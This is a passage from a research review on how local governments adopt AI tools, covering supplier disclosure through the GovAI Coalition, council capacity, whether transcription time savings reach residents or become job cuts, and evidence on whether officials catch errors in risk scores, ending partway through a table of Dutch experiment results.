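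Employees also disagreed about who should check a tool once it is in use. The supplier of a gunshot detection system used by Hana's department provided no evaluations and no advice on how to do them, so she and her colleagues devised their own measures. Hugo, a chief information officer, welcomed such work because it taught his staff about AI and prevented the supplier from reporting only its best results. Seven interviewees thought monitoring was the supplier's job. Johnson and colleagues side with Hugo because a company has little reason to publish bad news about its own product. That seems right in principle, but monitoring is a heavier burden for cities with fewer staff.

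### The coalition that cities formed

In *Government AI Coalition*, the GovAI Coalition traces its origin to this problem. In 2023 staff in San José, California, asked companies about privacy and data use and found them hesitant to answer. Other governments had the same experience, and about 50 agencies met that November. In March 2024 the coalition published templates that any government could use, including an AI FactSheet with 23 questions for suppliers. It also offers standard contract terms that cover monitoring, audits and incident handling. Most of the cities Johnson and colleagues studied planned to use selected parts of these templates.

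Tech Policy Press' *The Power of the Collective Purse* compares the GovAI Coalition to a trade union, because cities can together make demands that a single city is too small a customer to make. *San Jose moves GovAI coalition into non-profit model* (Andrews, 2026) reports that the coalition had grown to include members in more than 900 agencies by April 2026, when San José's council approved its conversion into an independent non-profit.

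Growth has not yet produced much evidence from suppliers. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) examined 39 FactSheets that companies had completed by October 2025. They also interviewed nine people from suppliers and ten from American public bodies, mainly city IT and management staff, with one each from a housing agency, a county executive office and a procurement office. Twenty-one of the FactSheets contained no performance results. Some of the others gave a figure, such as 90 percent accuracy in "internal testing", without describing the test. None reported a test on publicly available data. Companies explained the purpose of their products much better, and some answered the question about performance by describing how much staff time the product would save.

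Some of the suppliers' reasons were straightforward. The coalition publishes many of the FactSheets, so companies assumed that competitors would read them. Firms that build on another company's language model often do not know what went into it. Some suppliers also saw the form mainly as advertising. A few buyers wanted little more than advertising, including a finance specialist from a small city who did not care how the AI worked as long as it solved the problem.

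Unlike union members, who can stop work together, coalition members mostly buy separately, so a company that leaves a question half-answered can still find a city willing to pay. Suppliers have to complete a FactSheet to join the coalition, but its reviewers mainly check that the form is complete, not that the answers are good. Kuehnert and colleagues, who did their research in partnership with the coalition's leaders, recommend using FactSheets to start a conversation and advise against certifying products based on FactSheets alone. They suggest adding independent audits, trials and exchanges between governments that have used the same product.

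Cities may gain more power by contracting with vendors jointly than by questioning them jointly. The coalition now runs a contract hub with templates and cooperative agreements. If one well-staffed city negotiates good terms on data and testing, smaller cities can piggyback on them. Piggybacking currently lets AI avoid scrutiny, but in this case it would let smaller cities benefit from the scrutiny the first city had already done.

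### National ambitions and local capacity

British councils face the same difficulties while the national government urges them to move faster. For *Fault Lines*, Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026) held semi-structured interviews of 30 to 45 minutes with 17 people across the UK public sector between June and August 2025. They included policymakers, practitioners, technical specialists and people from charities and consultancies, so only some worked for councils. Part of the study covered services for children with special educational needs and disabilities, which councils have a legal duty to provide.

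The government's 2025 action plan tells public bodies to pilot AI rapidly and scale up what works. Its rules on AI are mostly broad principles, such as fairness and transparency, which each sector has to turn into practice. Interviewees thought this left the hardest work to organisations with few people who could do it. One cited a government review that found digital and data specialists made up only 2 percent of local public sector staff, compared with 6 percent across the UK public sector. Another described an AI policy full of jargon and "buried somewhere". Councils can use a data protection impact assessment to examine the risks before they start a project, but one participant said that "doing best practice is only for councils with a certain amount of capacity".

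The interviewees' complaints about suppliers resembled those in the United States. One participant described councils as "at the mercy of vendors to an extent", because they could report what they needed but had no guarantee the company would act on it promptly. Another said the few specialist suppliers to local government wanted to add their own AI to their products and charge councils for it. Lyu and colleagues put Microsoft's public contracts since 2018 at more than £1 billion, nearly three times the total for the next-largest supplier, Palantir.

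In special educational needs, a council also has to know what counts as a good result. The law requires support to fit the individual child, and one participant said that parents' greatest fear was that "all the plans will start looking the same". A council could measure how quickly a tool drafts a plan, but judging whether the plan still describes a particular child takes a specialist's expertise, which neither an IT department nor a supplier can provide.

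Swedish municipalities run most local services and have wide freedom in how they do it. Kadarla, Jonathan and Perjons, in *From Readiness to Public Value*, surveyed officials in 30 of the country's 290 municipalities in February and March 2025. The IT managers, department heads, digital strategists and policy advisers who took part answered a questionnaire with some open questions instead of giving interviews. About 70 percent rated their technical infrastructure as good or very good. But in the open answers, officials described old systems that did not work together and "data locked in systems". They also found data protection law and the EU's AI Act hard to interpret, and each municipality had to interpret them for itself.

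The researchers tested whether support from leaders, public trust and budget predicted how far a municipality had adopted AI. Only leadership support was a statistically significant predictor. Budget may still matter, because a survey of 30 would detect a true correlation of 0.3 between budget and adoption only about a third of the time. Officials who work on AI may also rate their leaders as supportive because the projects are going well. The written answers are more useful. In them, officials said that AI projects lost out to immediate administrative needs, and that sharing projects with other municipalities spread the cost and the risk.

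### Small and rural places

Most of this evidence comes from places with an IT department. Route Fifty's *While Washington talks AI, 16,000 small towns are on their own* (2026) reports that more than 10,000 of the roughly 19,500 municipalities in the United States have fewer than 1,000 residents. Researchers often miss these towns because they survey city managers, and many small towns do not have one. In Pennsylvania, nearly 90 percent of municipalities have fewer than 10,000 residents, and a handful of employees may run everything from purchasing to payroll, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI Reached Local Governments Before Policy Did*.

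*What Municipalities Really Want* (Croce and Siddiki, 2025) reports survey responses from 52 municipal leaders in New York State, many of them from rural towns and villages. A third said that their municipality already used AI tools, according to *New Research*, a summary by the state's association of counties (NYSAC). The leaders were fairly comfortable with AI for internal work and for giving residents information. They were much less comfortable with AI in democratic processes such as deliberation, and rural officials were the most apprehensive because they valued human judgement and personal contact. They also worried about accuracy and about older residents with poor access to technology.

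A third of the 52 responses is only about 17 municipalities, so the survey cannot establish how common AI is in rural New York. But it does suggest that small places are already using AI. They have started with consumer tools, which are the most likely to be used without a formal review, and a village clerk may have no colleague who could do one.

### Four different shortages

When officials say they lack capacity, they may mean they are short of money, technical skill, legal knowledge or bargaining power. Fixing one of these shortages may do little to fix the others.

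Councils can now afford an AI tool more easily than they can afford to supervise it. A $20 subscription can create a week of work for whoever has to assess its risks, test it and train people to use it. A grant that pays only for licences therefore makes the problem worse. Funding for a reviewer would help more, and several small councils could share the post.

More money does not guarantee that councils can hire people with technical skills, because they compete with private companies for the same people. But not every council needs to be able to evaluate a language model itself. Interviewees in the American cities wanted an independent body to vet products for them. A shared set of test questions for housing chatbots, for example, would let a city compare suppliers without employing a data scientist. The city would still need someone who knows its own housing rules to check answers about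 them.

Legal knowledge is probably the easiest of the four to share. Swedish municipalities all work under the same data protection law, so a clear national answer to a common question could spare up to 290 of them from finding their own. Standard contract clauses do the same for American cities, although state and local laws differ. But central guidance has to be specific to be useful. A housing officer needs to know which records she may put into which tool, and she can't work that out from a principle such as "transparency".

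None of this forces suppliers to answer questions. Jennifer could take a course on accuracy measures and still receive no figures. To have bargaining power, a city must be able to refuse a supplier. For that, it needs reviewers with authority over purchases, contracts it can leave and preferably an alternative supplier. Buying jointly with other cities helps, and some British councils have built their own tools for particular needs. Several American interviewees thought the law should require basic disclosures from every supplier, so that cities would not have to bargain for them. Such a law would most help villages, which will never be large enough customers to negotiate.

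### When caution becomes a reason never to learn

People who want councils to go ahead with AI reply that expertise comes largely from use, so an organisation that waits until it is ready may never become ready. One participant in the British study said that inertia was the biggest risk, and another said that "the biggest risk is not doing it". Both seem to have been consultants, and the second had designed an AI drafting tool, so they had more to gain from adoption than a council officer would.

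Their main argument, which does not depend on their motives, is that staff find their own tools when employers are slow to provide a safe one. Participants described practitioners who pasted sensitive information about children into public chatbots. One reported that council traffic to ChatGPT had grown by well over a thousand users a month, which shows that a cautious policy had not kept AI out of the council, although it does not show what people typed. In a 2025 consultation by the Local Government Association, which represents councils in England and Wales, only 3 percent of the councils that responded had completely banned generative AI on their devices. A lack of guidance and training seems to be a more common problem than a ban.

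By 2020, the Queensland and American managers had already chosen to introduce AI in small steps. Yigitcanlar and colleagues call this approach "trial-and-error" and contrast it with the "wait-and-see" approach of many councils. Hugo's evaluations are a later example of learning this way. The British participants who worked with universities thought partnerships helped councils move faster.

Trial and error depends on a council noticing the errors, which is much easier for some uses than for others. If the camera on the garbage truck reports a pothole that is not there, the road crew finds out when it arrives. If a tool leaves one of a child's needs out of a support plan, the parents may not notice, and the school may follow the plan for a year. A council with one part-time IT officer can reasonably start with pothole detection and wait to use AI for support plans until someone who knows the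 children has time to check them.

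## Does time saved reach residents, or become heavier caseloads and job cuts?

A council can give specialists time to check an AI-drafted support plan only if it has staff hours to spare. Supporters of AI expect the tools to free up those hours and also give residents more time with officials. In Somerset Council's *Somerset social workers save time on admin thanks to AI tool*, a practitioner says the transcription tool Magic Notes has "freed me up to do more of that face-to-face".

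Critics, including public-sector unions, expect employers to respond to the time saved by raising targets, cutting posts and reducing services. Supporters and critics mostly agree that the tools save some time on some tasks, so evidence of a saving does not settle the argument. A social worker who finishes her notes two hours early might visit a family again, take on another case or go home on time, or her team might lose a post.

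### The critics' case

Shorey (2025) makes this case at length in *AI and Government Workers*, written for the Roosevelt Institute, an American think tank. She writes about clerks, benefits interviewers and other administrative staff in state and local government, drawing on news reports, academic work, public documents and private meetings with practitioners and technology companies. These sources show what can happen to these workers, but not how often it does.

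Shorey argues that AI can make work more intense even when it saves time. A chatbot answers the simple questions, and staff get the complicated ones from people the chatbot couldn't help, who are often already frustrated. The average call may get shorter, but staff have one hard conversation after another. Staff also have to correct the mistakes residents make on online forms that a caseworker once helped them complete.

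Nevada was developing a tool to draft decisions for a backlog of 40,000 unemployment appeals, with staff approving or overriding each draft. Shorey cites legal experts who warn that a system designed for speed can make the staff reviewing its drafts feel they must hurry too.

She also expects employers to undervalue the skills that make these tools safe to use. A bilingual clerk may spend less time translating and more time correcting machine translations. If her managers believe the machine does the whole job, they have less reason to pay for her language skills or to replace her when she leaves, even though colleagues who do not speak the language cannot check the translations.

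Shorey's main argument about jobs is that governments are already deciding to cut staff before the technology can do the work. They are short of money and cannot fill vacancies, so they turn to AI to cover the gap, which may leave no spare time to return to anyone. Her historical example is Indiana, which replaced caseworkers' interviews for food and medical assistance with online forms and a call centre. Denials rose by 50 percent, and many of the remaining state employees, who had to correct the errors, burned out and left. That system was not AI in the current sense, but a council could make the same staffing decision with a better tool.

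Some of her evidence is weaker. She cites a survey in which more than 75 percent of workers said AI had added to their workload in at least one way, but the freelance marketplace Upwork ran it, and it covered workers in general rather than local government staff. Better models would resolve some of her complaints about errors, but her concern about jobs would remain, because a finance director can argue more strongly for removing a post when the tool needs little checking.

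### Where four hours can go

An invented example shows how one tool can satisfy either side. A social worker makes 12 visits a week and spends 45 minutes writing up each, which takes nine hours. Her council gives her a transcription tool that takes five minutes to set up at each visit. She then has to check the draft, so the hours she saves in a week are:

visits × (writing time − set-up time − checking time) / 60

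If she spends 20 minutes checking each draft, she saves 12 × (45 − 5 − 20) / 60 = 4 hours, and her paperwork falls from nine hours to five. If each check takes 40 minutes, the paperwork still takes nine hours.

Suppose the social worker does save the four hours, but her manager fills them with two more cases that need two hours a week each. The families she already had see no more of her, but two other families now have a social worker. If those families had been on a waiting list, this benefits residents in a way that someone looking only at her caseload would miss.

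The finance department may count the same hours as a post it could cut. If nine social workers each save four hours a week, they save 36 hours between them, which is a full-time job in a council with a 36-hour week. But they save that time 20 minutes at a time over 108 visits, and nobody can do a missing colleague's home visits in 20-minute gaps.

A council could account for the time like this:

hours saved = extra time with current residents + time on new cases + less unpaid overtime + other work + paid hours cut

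Time saved may only reduce unpaid overtime, which is easy to overlook because it never appeared in the budget. According to McLean (2026), in *AI tool helping social workers in Dumfries and Galloway manage workloads*, social workers there had been averaging 44.65 hours a week on 36-hour contracts. Even if Magic Notes saves each of them a full nine hours a week, 8.65 of those hours would go to eliminating overtime, leaving about 20 minutes. Staff would be much better off, and residents might benefit from less tired social workers who stay in the job longer, but the council would have almost no extra staff time to use for visits or to cut.

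### A survey in four regions

Social workers' accounts of time saved come mostly from people who chose to use a transcription tool. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a much larger and more varied group of 3,362 public sector workers in the UK (999), the United States (950), South Africa (845) and seven EU countries (568). A little over a third were in local government, and more than half worked in education or healthcare. The researchers, most of whom worked at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, ran the survey online in March 2025 and published it in November 2026.

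Among people who had used generative AI, 79 percent said it had improved their productivity, and 67 percent said it freed up time for more creative or enjoyable work. Only 29 percent said it had increased what their employer expected of them.

The 29 percent combines very different places and professions, so it may be weaker evidence against the critics than it seems. More than half of the South African users reported higher expectations, compared with fewer than a fifth in the UK, the EU and the United States. Nearly half of the users in technology and digital services said more was expected of them, compared with around 20 percent in other professions.

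One possible explanation is that many respondents had started using AI on their own, and employers who don't know about this use would not raise targets because of it. South African respondents and technology staff were also the most likely to say that their organisation had adopted AI. If expectations rise after employers adopt the tools, the low figures from Europe and the United States may not last. However, finance staff reported fairly high organisational adoption without the same rise in expectations. The South African sample was also younger and included more supervisors and technology workers.

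Supervisors were more likely than other users to say generative AI had made them more productive (85 percent versus 75 percent). Esnaashari and colleagues suggest this may be because supervisors do more drafting, summarising and reporting. If so, managers who set caseloads based on their own experience of the tool could overestimate how much it helps housing officers.

The survey is weak evidence about how common any of this is. Respondents came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and received about £1.20 for seven minutes. Its users are probably more comfortable with technology than the average public employee. The researchers did not weight the answers to match each country's workforce, and they asked the questions in English in every country. Only 188 respondents worked in social welfare and housing, and about half of them had used generative AI, so the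 results for AI users in those services come from roughly 90 people across ten countries.

Workers' reports that they are more productive also don't show what happened to the time they saved. In the team's earlier survey, from 2023, British health service staff thought AI could save them a day a week, and the researchers suggested this might strengthen the case for a four-day week. They now say higher demands might absorb that time, and they recommend that employers track workload and wellbeing as well as output.

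### Twenty-two councils and a questionnaire

The British government's pilot of Minute, its own transcription tool, seems likely to offer firmer figures. The Local Government Association's *Community led innovation in local government* reports that i.AI, the government team that built Minute, chose 25 English councils from 52 applicants in 2025 for a planned six-week trial. Each put forward 25 users. Three councils dropped out, and the other 22 all completed a questionnaire afterwards.

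Councils gave Minute an average of 8.5 out of 10 when asked how likely they were to recommend it, but the published sample questionnaire has no question about time saved. It mostly covers the support councils received, the obstacles they met and how they would like to run the tool in future. One question asked how much of their use was in frontline meetings with residents and how much was in supervision, committees and internal meetings. The report does not include the answers, which would help to show how much of any time saved came from meetings with residents.

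The report's claims about time saved come from i.AI's separate research with users. Some said Minute had halved their note-taking time, and one council estimated that it cut the time spent recapping meetings by up to 90 percent, depending on the type of meeting. These are users' impressions of an early version, collected by the team that made it.

A user's estimate of time saved also leaves out the time her colleagues spend on the tool. Minute cost less than £3 per user per month to run, but 41 percent of the councils took more than a month to complete their internal checks on data protection and other risks. Council staff also trained users, solved technical problems and encouraged people who had given up to try again. Wokingham ran weekly drop-in sessions. Much of this work would shrink after the first few months, so it matters less for a permanent service than for a pilot. But a council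 that counts only the users' hours will overstate how much time it saves early on.

### What 101 case studies say about time

In *AI in Local Government*, Fenning (2026) reviewed 101 published case studies from British councils for a University of Birmingham project. He also interviewed 35 people from 22 organisations between October 2025 and February 2026. The interviewees included council officers, central government staff, academics and people from membership bodies and private companies.

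Only 44 of the case studies quantified the benefits, and 14 gave a monetary value. Suppliers had written some of the case studies about their own products, and some of the benefits were forecasts. Fenning could not verify the figures and found little explanation of how councils had calculated them. He still judged the efficiency gains from transcription and note-taking significant, partly because an officer who attended a meeting can check the notes quickly.

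Two of the highest reported time savings come from the AI tool Magic Notes. In the Local Government Association's *Kingston Council*, social workers in that London borough reported saving an average of 50 to 60 percent of their time on case notes and assessments. Swindon, in south-west England, tried the tool in 184 frontline meetings and reported a 63 percent cut in administrative time.

Community Care's *AI tool improves direct work in adult social care despite accuracy concerns* reports that during Swindon's trial, which ran from April to July 2024, time spent on follow-up case notes fell from four hours to one and a half. The average assessment conversation fell from 90 minutes to 35.

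The second saving reduced the time staff spent talking to residents. The conversation may well have improved, since a social worker who is not typing has fewer reasons to pause, and a resident with a painful back might prefer 35 minutes to 90. But unless someone spent the other 55 minutes on that resident, she got less contact than before. A council that adds the two savings together would count her shorter conversation as a success without finding out whether she had said everything she needed to.

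Councils are often unsure whether residents have benefited. In a 2025 Local Government Association survey, which Fenning cites, 18 percent of respondents reported benefits for service users, 25 percent said the benefits were negligible and 57 percent did not know.

Fenning's interviewees said that staff were doing unpaid overtime and did not always have time to follow their council's own procedures. Some of the reported savings therefore reduced overwork or let staff do the job properly, which could improve services without increasing the number of visits. One interviewee said councils face "effectively limitless demand".

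AI can also add to the demand on councils. Interviewees described residents using it to write complaints, planning objections and freedom of information requests, sometimes in bulk. Councils must by law respond to many of these. Some residents will be getting help they need to make a good case, while others may be trying to overload the system. In both cases, officers may save time on their own letters only to spend it answering letters that residents wrote with AI.

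### Posts that disappear quietly

Fenning found no evidence that AI had changed the number of council jobs, though a few interviewees thought hiring might slow. This is useful evidence against claims that mass redundancies had already happened, but much weaker evidence that jobs were safe, because councils publish case studies largely to show their successes and would be unlikely to mention redundancies in them.

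One officer described a smaller change at her council, where a team of three writes education, health and care plans, which set out the support a child with special educational needs should receive. The team's business case for the next three years depended on cutting one of the three posts. No permanent employee would be dismissed, because the post was vacant and expensive agency staff had been covering it. Interviewees also expected AI to reduce entry-level roles first.

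Some of the clearest cash savings come from no longer paying for work by people who aren't counted in a council's staff numbers. Swindon used to pay more than £600 to have a short document turned into Easy Read, a format that uses simple language and pictures. Its AI tool does this for 7 to 10 pence. Residents could get many more accessible documents, but the people who used to produce them lose the work.

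Councils also face budget pressure to cut jobs. A council can spend money on AI expecting to save more later, but Fenning notes that such projects are harder to justify without plans to reduce staff. Freeing an hour of a social worker's time saves money only if the council can stop paying for an hour somewhere else. Supporters sometimes count the same hours twice when they promise both more time with residents and large cash savings.

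Worcestershire County Council in England is a more direct example. In November 2026, it was consulting on cutting the equivalent of 22 full-time roles in children's and adult social care, according to a BBC report relayed in *Worcestershire council eyes AI as 22 social care roles face axe* (Eichler, 2026). AI would take over administrative work, and a transcription tool called Beam Notes could free 20 to 30 percent of social workers' time.

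Unison, a large public-service union, said it was "deeply concerned" and called the roles "critical to safeguarding". The council's deputy leader, Adam Kent, replied that AI was a way to transform services, not to remove staff, and would improve productivity and accuracy.

At a saving of 20 to 30 percent, about 73 to 110 full-time social workers would have to give up all the time they saved to equal 22 posts. They could not also use that time for longer visits. If the posts belong to support staff, social workers might have to take on those colleagues' work other than paperwork, such as chasing a school for information or rearranging a missed appointment.

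Still, this was only a consultation, and it does not show that AI caused the proposed cuts. Worcestershire faced a £98 million budget gap for the following year and planned to remove the equivalent of 100 jobs in total. It would probably have looked for savings in social care even without Beam Notes. The case fits Shorey's argument that the decision to cut comes first and AI then helps to justify it. It also shows that Fenning's finding on jobs applied only up to early 2026.

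### Measuring time instead of asking about it

*The Main Barrier to AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (2026) measured how long cases took, rather than how much time staff felt they had saved, in two internal control offices in the government of Brazil's Federal District. Staff took a course on using AI and then worked with free versions of commercial tools, with a person reviewing the output. Average processing time fell from 17.9 to 14.7 days in one office and from 34 to 17 days in the other.

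The study compared each office only with its own past, not with similar offices that didn't use AI. A simpler mix of cases, or the attention that came with the training, could explain some of the improvement. Processing time also differs from working time, since a file that needs only an hour's work can wait in a queue for two weeks. These offices oversee other parts of government, so a faster case may help residents only indirectly.

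*Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) is based on a survey, but it covers far more kinds of work than a transcription pilot. The average time saving across 156 tasks was 1.9 percent, and drafting documents was among the activities that saved the most. Ten tasks took longer with AI, mainly those involving physical coordination or customer complaints, which is consistent with Shorey's account of officials dealing with frustrated callers.

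A small average saving is consistent with large savings on case notes. The hypothetical social worker saves four hours a week, which is 44 percent of the time she used to spend writing but only 11 percent of her 36-hour week. A manager who assumes that AI saves 44 percent of her whole week will expect her to take on far more extra cases than she can.

Staff may be able to save some time without AI by writing less. The National Workload Action Group's *Artificial Intelligence AI in case recording*, written for England's Department for Education in 2025, observes that social workers spend more time than necessary because they record too much. One of Fenning's interviewees asked colleagues who wanted help with minutes whether anyone read them. If AI makes long notes much easier to produce, staff may write more of them, and the next social worker will have more to read before visiting the family.

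### What would settle the question

A convincing trial would compare similar teams or councils that start using a tool at different times, in an order drawn by lot. The Minute pilot had 52 applicants for 25 places, and its organisers chose councils for their proposed uses and regional balance. If they had drawn lots among the suitable applicants, those not picked could have served as a comparison group.

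Both groups would record how long staff spent writing, checking drafts and meeting residents, including work done at home in the evening. They would also need to report cases per worker, waiting times, agency spending, vacancies and deleted posts. The comparison group is essential because most councils are short of money and might cut posts anyway. If councils cut posts at the same rate in both groups, budgets would be the more likely cause. If they cut posts faster where staff used the tool, the critics would have much stronger evidence than a single consultation in Worcestershire.

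A longer visit can still be a bad one, so the trial would need more than time records. Researchers would have to ask residents whether they felt heard, and check whether they received the right support and waited less for it.

Such a study would also have to run for at least a year and include a budget round. A manager is unlikely to raise caseloads during a six-week pilot, when she is trying to persuade staff to use the tool, but she may do so the following spring, when she has to justify its cost to the finance department.

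## Do officials notice when the tool is wrong?

In interviews, officials usually say that they check a tool's output and overrule it when it is wrong. This is hard to take on trust, because one Allegheny hotline worker said that scores never led them to change a recommendation, then changed one after seeing a high score. Experiments and records of real decisions are a better test, though much of this research concerns scores and recommendations, not text that a tool has drafted.

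### Why an override rate proves little

The easiest figure for a manager to collect is how often staff overrule the tool. Suppose a tool recommends whether to approve or refuse 1,000 applications for an emergency housing grant, and 100 of its recommendations are wrong. If staff overrule 50 of the 1,000, the override rate is 5 percent, but the effect on applicants depends on which 50 they overrule.

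| | Tool's errors corrected | Correct recommendations overturned | Total errors afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody overrules the tool | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Staff mostly overrule errors | 40 | 10 | 70 |
| Staff mostly overrule correct advice | 5 | 45 | 140 |

For a yes-or-no decision, the sum is:

total errors = tool's errors + overrides − 2 × overrides that corrected an error

With 50 overrides, staff reduce the number of errors only if more than 25 of the overrides are right. The staff in the last row corrected five errors with their 50 overrides. One in ten of the tool's recommendations was wrong, so overriding 50 chosen at random would have corrected about as many.

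Adding up errors also treats them all as equal, which officials rarely do. A child protection office may accept several unnecessary visits to avoid missing one child in danger, so its staff could increase the total number of errors and still be using their discretion sensibly.

The override rate is an upper limit on how often staff openly correct the tool's errors. If the rate is very low, either the tool is seldom wrong or most of its errors stand, unless staff change the results in some other way.

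### Polish job offices

From 2014 to 2019, Poland's county labour offices used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, according to GISWatch, a series of reports on human rights and the internet. The software scored each person's answers to 24 questions, taking eight of the answers from the office's records. The profile determined what help a person could apply for. About a third of people received the third profile, which shut them out of most programmes, and they could not appeal.

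The counsellor who conducted the interview could change the profile. *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, cites 2015 ministry figures showing that 49.3 percent of counsellors had done this at least once, but that they had changed only 0.58 percent of all profiles. If the software had put even 5 percent of people in the wrong profile (a hypothetical figure), counsellors would have openly corrected at most 12 percent of its mistakes.

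Counsellors were reluctant to make changes partly because they had to write a justification, which took time and which the ministry could inspect. The software also displayed a warning, highlighted in green, that the system registered every change. Counsellors were already short of time, with an average of 234 unemployed people for each of them in 2014. That December the average profiling interview lasted 5.2 minutes, and in 2015 most took four minutes or less, which leaves at most 15 seconds for each question the counsellor had to ask.

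But the counsellors had a good deal of influence over the profile before the software produced it. They asked the questions in their own words, and the unemployed person could not see the possible answers or which one the counsellor ticked. When asked what made it hard to find work, some people said they were homeless, which was not among the 22 options. One counsellor might tick "too much competition" for such a person, and another might look for a health problem that was on the list. Some counsellors made sure that the person ended up in the third profile whatever the scoring suggested. None of this counted as an override, because the counsellors changed the tool's inputs rather than its result, as the Wisconsin staff did when they raised children's needs scores.

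*When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022), a later study based on interviews, documents and statistics, found that staff were reluctant to overrule the algorithm even though they were critical of it. It attributes this partly to policy and to how the offices were organised. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) adds the staff's professionalism and the technology itself as reasons, and notes that earlier research had focused on the limits of human thinking. According to *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), an article from the German internet research institute HIIG, many clerks treated the computer as the final decision-maker, while others used the profile as one part of a wider assessment or adjusted it to what the unemployed person wanted.

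The 0.58 percent figure therefore reflects a mix of agreement with the tool, caution, haste and quiet workarounds. The ministry's figures also do not show whether the changed profiles were better than the original ones.

### When Allegheny's scores were miscalculated

It is hard to tell whether an override was right, because real cases seldom give any indication of the correct answer. A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, accidentally created an exception. After the county introduced its child welfare score in August 2016, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, which could make a family's history look emptier than it was. Information about the adults in a case also changed over time. Because of both problems, staff sometimes saw a score that differed from the one the model should have produced.

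*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores staff had seen and the decisions they made. The data covered 11,802 reports of possible maltreatment from January 2015 to December 2017, before and after staff began using the tool, and excluded reports that the law required the county to investigate. An experiment would have been unethical because it would have meant deliberately showing child protection staff false scores.

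Staff were more likely to dismiss a report when the tool had flagged it for mandatory investigation by mistake. They investigated 57 percent of those reports, compared with 66 percent of all the reports flagged for mandatory investigation. Some of the investigations into wrongly flagged families may still have been justified, since a caller can describe something alarming about a family with little history.

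Staff did better with scores that were too low. Among reports that showed a score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those that should have scored higher and around 30 percent of the rest. Of the reports they investigated, more than half of those scored too low led to services for the family, compared with 15 percent of the others. This is some evidence that the extra investigations were worthwhile, although the same agency decided who received services.

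In this study, a score counts as an "error" if it differs from the one the model should have given, whether or not it was wrong about the child. A correctly calculated score can still be badly wrong about a family, and how staff responded to the fault doesn't show whether they recognise those cases.

Staff also probably did not notice the fault itself. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that they might have detected it if the tool had displayed the information behind each score. Staff had heard the call and could look up the family's correct history in the county's database. A screener who saw three earlier reports there could recommend an investigation without suspecting that the tool had counted none. Such decisions protect families, but nobody learns from them that the software needs repair.

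The records do not fit the simpler explanation that staff ignored the score. After the tool arrived, staff still investigated around 45 percent of all reports, but the share they investigated among reports that deserved a flag rose from 58 to 71 percent. Yet within this group, they investigated at about the same rate whatever score they saw, even when it was far too low. Perhaps the tool made them pay more attention to family history in general, but decision records cannot confirm that.

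De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that staff had other sources of information, had time to consult them, and had learned to make these decisions before the score existed. It is unclear whether people hired later would do as well. The researchers are also unsure whether explanations would help, because staff who see a neat summary of the reasons for a score may stop looking at the original data.

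### A randomised trial in Colorado

The Allegheny records show how staff treated miscalculated scores, but not whether having scores made children safer. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2026) tested this in a large Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reported families to investigate. The researchers randomly assigned 4,681 children, by household, to have their scores shown to the team or hidden from it. About 170 workers took part.

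Like Allegheny's, the score ran from 1 to 20 and predicted removal from home within two years. It was based mostly on the family's past contact with child protection services and did not use the new allegation. Teams could choose whether to consult it, and they wrote it down in at least 73 percent of the cases where it was available.

Grimon and Mills then used the children's hospital records to build an index of harm from six kinds of visit associated with maltreatment, such as visits for injuries or exposure to drugs. The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower among children whose scores the teams could see. This is about a ninth of the gap between children who were removed to foster care during the trial and those who were not. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21 percent lower, but if the score made no difference, a gap at least that large would still occur by chance about seven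 times in 100. The researchers had chosen the six kinds of visit in advance, but not how to combine them, and a simple count of visits gave a weaker result. The trial is good evidence that the score helped, though the size of the benefit is uncertain.

When the score was available, investigators found injuries on about 11 percent of the children they visited, compared with 6 percent when it was not. Children whom the teams decided not to investigate also had somewhat lower levels of later harm. The teams seem to have achieved these results by choosing better among families in ways the score did not capture, rather than by following the score. They investigated about 30 percent of reports with or without it, and they did not investigate high-scoring children more often.

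The teams' notes offer a clue about how this happened. When the teams could see a score, they more often used words such as "new", "prior" and "immediate", and more often mentioned siblings or custody. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved the teams some of the work of piecing together a family's past, so they could concentrate on what had changed. The benefits were largest when the teams expressed uncertainty in their notes or the discussion was long. This fits the idea that Allegheny's staff used the history behind the score as well as the score itself.

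An override rate would mean little here, because the score did not recommend anything. A score of 17 might prompt a team to ask what had happened since the last report, and the team might then decide against another visit after learning that the agency had visited a month earlier.

The trial did not include false scores, so it cannot show how many the teams would have caught. It also had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, which the law would not have allowed. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams did better with the score than they would have if they had always followed it, but this estimate relies on modelling.

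Other agencies could easily copy some of the trial's less obvious conditions. The teams heard the whole allegation before they looked at the score. They knew what information went into the score, and their training included examples of where it would mislead them. A child with no history could have a low score even when the caller had clearly described sexual abuse, which the law required the agency to investigate.

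Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How do human child welfare workers respond to machine generated risk scores*, found that caseworkers were also unlikely to change their decisions to match a score. The caseworkers said that the algorithm relied too much on the past and lacked context. But the researchers found no opposition to such tools in principle, whereas some other officials want no score at all.

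### Three Dutch experiments on following advice

Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine despite contrary evidence, is well documented among pilots and in healthcare. In *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) tested for it in Dutch public decisions. They also tested for selective adherence, which here means following advice more readily when it fits an ethnic stereotype.

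Participants imagined sitting on a school board that had to let one of three new teachers go. For each teacher, they saw a short written assessment from a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written assessment, so the two always conflicted. Half were told that an algorithm had produced the scores, and half that consultants had.

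The first two experiments, in February and March 2020, involved 605 and 904 members of the public, who can sit on such boards in the Netherlands. The third, in February 2021, involved 1,345 civil servants from national ministries, provinces, municipalities, water boards, defence and the police. This table shows the share who followed the score and dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher.

| Participants | Score from an algorithm | Score from human experts |
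|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

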